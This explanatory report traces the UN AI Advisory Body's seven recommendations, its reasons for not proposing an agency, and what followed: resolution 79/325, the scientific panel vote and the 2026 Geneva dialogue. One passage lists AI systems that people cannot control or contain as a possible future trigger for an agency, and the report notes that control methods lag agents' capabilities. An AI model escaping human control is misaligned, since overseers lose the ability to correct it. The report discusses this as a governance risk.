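The Body looked at which countries took part in seven AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US took part in all seven, while 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none.

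The first figure is less striking than it looks, because the list included a G7 statement and only the G7's seven member countries could have joined everything on it. The Body also left out UN agreements, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The figure of 118 is harder to dismiss, because it would be the same without the G7 statement. The 118 countries include 48 of 54 in Africa and 44 of 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group that covers Western Europe, North America and Australia.

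The Body repeated its concern about incompatible rules and added that governments might not turn their promises into results. The number of AI standards from the main international standards organisations had risen from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, but the organisations had not agreed on what "fairness" or "safety" meant. This assessment, like the rest of the report, was a majority consensus.

### The seven recommendations

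The Body's first proposal was an international scientific panel of unpaid experts. They would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on how AI could help with the Sustainable Development Goals, and extra reports when new dangers appeared. The panel was meant partly to narrow the knowledge gap between companies with expensive AI laboratories and everyone else.

Governments would discuss the panel's findings at a policy dialogue held twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. They would also compare their rules, try to make them more interoperable, and voluntarily share reports of serious AI incidents that their own agencies could not handle. The Body suggested that governments lead one part of each session and use another to hear from outsiders, "in particular, technology companies and civil society representatives".

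Companies would have a more direct role in the third institution, an AI standards exchange, where their representatives would sit with standards organisations, civil society groups and members of the scientific panel. Together they would keep a register of definitions and standards, evaluate them and identify gaps. This was milder than the UN technical standards that CTA and WITSA had opposed, since existing organisations would presumably still write the standards. However, companies would help judge standards for their own products.

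Two recommendations were about access to AI. A capacity development network would link training centres around the world, ideally with one or two in each region, and give researchers and entrepreneurs computing time and data. A global fund would collect money, computing time and models from governments and companies, with both represented on its board. The Body gave examples such as a small model for training farmers in their own language, but did not promise poorer countries the computing power of a leading laboratory.

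The sixth recommendation was a global framework for the data used to train AI. It would set common definitions, standards for recording where data came from, and template contracts for sharing it. It would also encourage data trusts, in which owners pool their data and trustees control access on the owners' terms. Through a trust, several hospitals could let researchers train a model on patient records while keeping their legal rights over the records. The framework would not create new data rights, and its results would not need to be binding law.

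Finally, the Body wanted a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six institutions and advise the Secretary-General.

### Why the Body did not propose an agency

The Body's terms of reference allowed it to propose an agency, but it gave two reasons for not doing so. Its consultations had not produced a convincing case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and member states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". The second reason concerns governments' willingness to pay for an agency rather than the need for one.

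The Body also compared AI with nuclear energy. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) system, countries receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and in return accept checks that they are not using it for weapons. The checks are feasible because nuclear energy depends on particular materials and well-defined processes, and governments control much of the equipment. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide. The Body expected neither to be true of AI weapons, and it noted that companies as well as governments hold the most powerful AI capabilities.

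This argument is stronger for AI in general than for the largest models, which need enormous computing clusters to train. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a Brookings briefing, that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. With both governments' permission, inspectors might therefore be able to monitor the training of the most powerful systems, even if they could not follow every copy of a finished model.

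The Body also considered less intrusive models. The International Civil Aviation Organization's shared standards provide interoperability, so a plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit. However, civil and military uses are easier to separate in aviation than in AI. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, works without a treaty. Its members review one another, and countries that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations.

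The Body named three developments that might justify an agency later:

- the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the use of systems that no one can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which it did not see in the systems of 2024

It also warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, their response might come too late. This is hard to reconcile with the list, since the second and third developments would mean that the threat had already emerged. In response, the Body proposed that the scientific panel keep watch and the policy dialogue share reports of incidents. This could shorten the delay, but governments would still have to negotiate an agency from scratch, and the Body did not say how they would measure any of the three developments.

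Co-chair Carme Artigas gave a different explanation in public. At a *Fortune* conference in November 2024, she argued that existing treaties and organisations already addressed many of the issues, citing the Geneva Convention for defence and the World Intellectual Property Organization for intellectual property (Burleigh, 2024, *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international agency*). Both apply to certain uses of AI, but neither makes anyone responsible for checking a dangerous model before its developer releases it.

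### Global Partners Digital's criticism

Global Partners Digital (GPD), which had supported the Body throughout its work, was disappointed. GPD's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) described the result as closer to a "plug-in" than to the ambitious plan the interim report had promised. GPD thought the Body had abandoned the principle of "form follows function" and was now filling gaps between existing initiatives. It saw much less emphasis on aligning countries' norms and standards, which had been central to functions 2 and 3.

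GPD also objected to putting most of the new work under one office, probably in New York. Civil society groups can currently approach many UN agencies and forums, and a single office might be more closed to them. The two complaints are in some tension, because aligning norms usually requires a central coordinator. GPD's answer was to rely on human rights standards and the UN bodies that already oversee them. Its most practical fear was that the UN would create another initiative with too little support to matter.

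### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, on 22 September 2024, committing themselves to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. IISD (2025), a sustainable development think tank, noted that the Body had recommended both, and Minkara, of the UN information centre in Washington, called the panel a direct product of the Body's work. The Body had released its final report only three days earlier, so most of its influence on the Compact must have come before then. It had published its interim report nine months before the Compact was adopted and briefed member states three times between January and April.

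Spain and Costa Rica then led negotiations on how the two institutions would work. In February 2025, CCIA asked that the panel include company experts and summarise existing research instead of starting new projects. It thought the dialogue should let countries exchange good practice without promoting particular regulations, and should avoid "advancing global governance of aspects of AI". It also proposed a steering committee to run the nominations, with one or two members each from government, industry, academia and other sectors.

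That April, CCIA (2025) sent edits to an early draft of the resolution. The draft provided for a committee of 20 experts and another of 40 advisers, and CCIA added "multistakeholder" to the description of each. It also asked for mechanisms to prevent "undue political interference" in the panel's work.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The panel became a single group of 40 members. The Secretary-General would recommend them and the Assembly would appoint them. CCIA got company scientists on the panel and a mandate to synthesise existing research, but not the steering committee it wanted. This is weak evidence of CCIA's influence, because the Body had already proposed a survey of research and had said its proposed dialogue would not mean global governance of all aspects of AI.

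The other five recommendations fared less well. The table compares each proposal with what had followed by August 2026.

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Adopted, with 40 members and an annual report |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Adopted but less often, with sessions in July 2026 and May 2027 |
| Standards exchange | Not among the institutions in resolution 79/325 |
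| Capacity development network | No new network in the resolution; capacity-building became a topic for the dialogue |
| Global fund | A report by the Secretary-General on options for voluntary financing |
| Data framework | A UN working group on data governance, under the Compact |
| AI office | No separate AI office in the resolution; the UN has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies with a wider remit |

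Governments therefore accepted the two institutions that mainly produce reports and discussion. They had so far agreed only to study or discuss options for the money and shared computing power the Body had requested. The United Nations describes the dialogue's task on capacity-building as making use of existing mechanisms, which is much less than a new network of centres.

### The American objection

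The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The US, which had requested the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

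The panel has no power to regulate, so that part of the objection was about what it might lead to. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, while the EU stressed scientific independence. The UK urged the panel's members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and settle disagreements. Ukraine abstained over Russia's nominee, citing his links to a state-owned bank.

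The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Most of the members are academics, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists researchers at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Microsoft and Salesforce were on BSA's 2024 member list. None of the 40 biographies mentions a post at BSA, and none of the Body's 39 members moved to the panel.

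### The first Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The two-day dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. About 4,000 people from more than 170 countries attended, according to *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a page by the German political foundation FES. Organisations and individuals had sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues noted that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

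The panel presented a preliminary report on subjects from economic effects to child safety. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Virginia Dignum, a former member of the Body, co-wrote an article on 8 July under a headline stating that the panel's preliminary report "does not establish its independence".

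The US took part despite its vote, but only at working level. A White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

Business groups also emphasised adoption. In May, USCIB (2026) had asked for a forum where organisations would show how they build and use AI. On the opening day, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) published a statement it had coordinated among business organisations (ICC, *Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks*, 2026). The businesses asked governments to invest in energy, networks and skills, make their rules interoperable, and assign each duty to whoever can best manage the risk. Espinel had made a similar case in 2023 for dividing duties between developers and deployers.

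A second version of the statement suggests that its supporters had different priorities. *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the African technology industry group AFICTA, has the same date and much of the same text, but lacks the sentence on dividing duties and ICC's section on trust and safety. ICC's version favours rules that allow data to cross borders, while AFICTA's asks governments to decide which data other countries may see, to protect "privacy and sovereignty".

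Neither version names its signatories, so the published texts do not show whether BSA signed. The United Nations' *Featured Attendees (2026)* (2026) lists neither Espinel nor anyone from BSA. It does list representatives of ICC, USCIB, Google and Microsoft, as well as seven former members of the Body, including Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. The list covers only a small fraction of the participants, so Espinel may still have attended.

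That same month, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped launch a separate body, the AI for Good Global Commission, in which some executives gained a more prominent role. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, the chief executives of Amazon and Nvidia, and James Manyika, who had co-chaired the Body. The commission comes closer to the equal footing with governments that CCIA wanted than anything in the dialogue's formal mandate, although its priority is internet access, not rules for AI.

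### What the UN forum can do

Before the Geneva session, Camelli and de Mooij of New York University argued in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that the UN must lead on global AI governance. Afterwards, even some of its own officials sounded cautious. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, was asked how the UN could give the Global South real power over the rules. She began by conceding that the UN is "always the sum of 193 member states", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

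Experts who met at a Brookings forum on 23 July were also divided. Several saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract. Participants doubted that the General Assembly in September would produce much unless the US and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving openly available models. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

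The US and China were meanwhile building groups of their own. In June, 34 countries joined the US in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The UN dialogue has a much wider membership than either group, but its future is less certain than the panel's. The panel's members serve until February 2029, while the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, when governments will also review the Compact.
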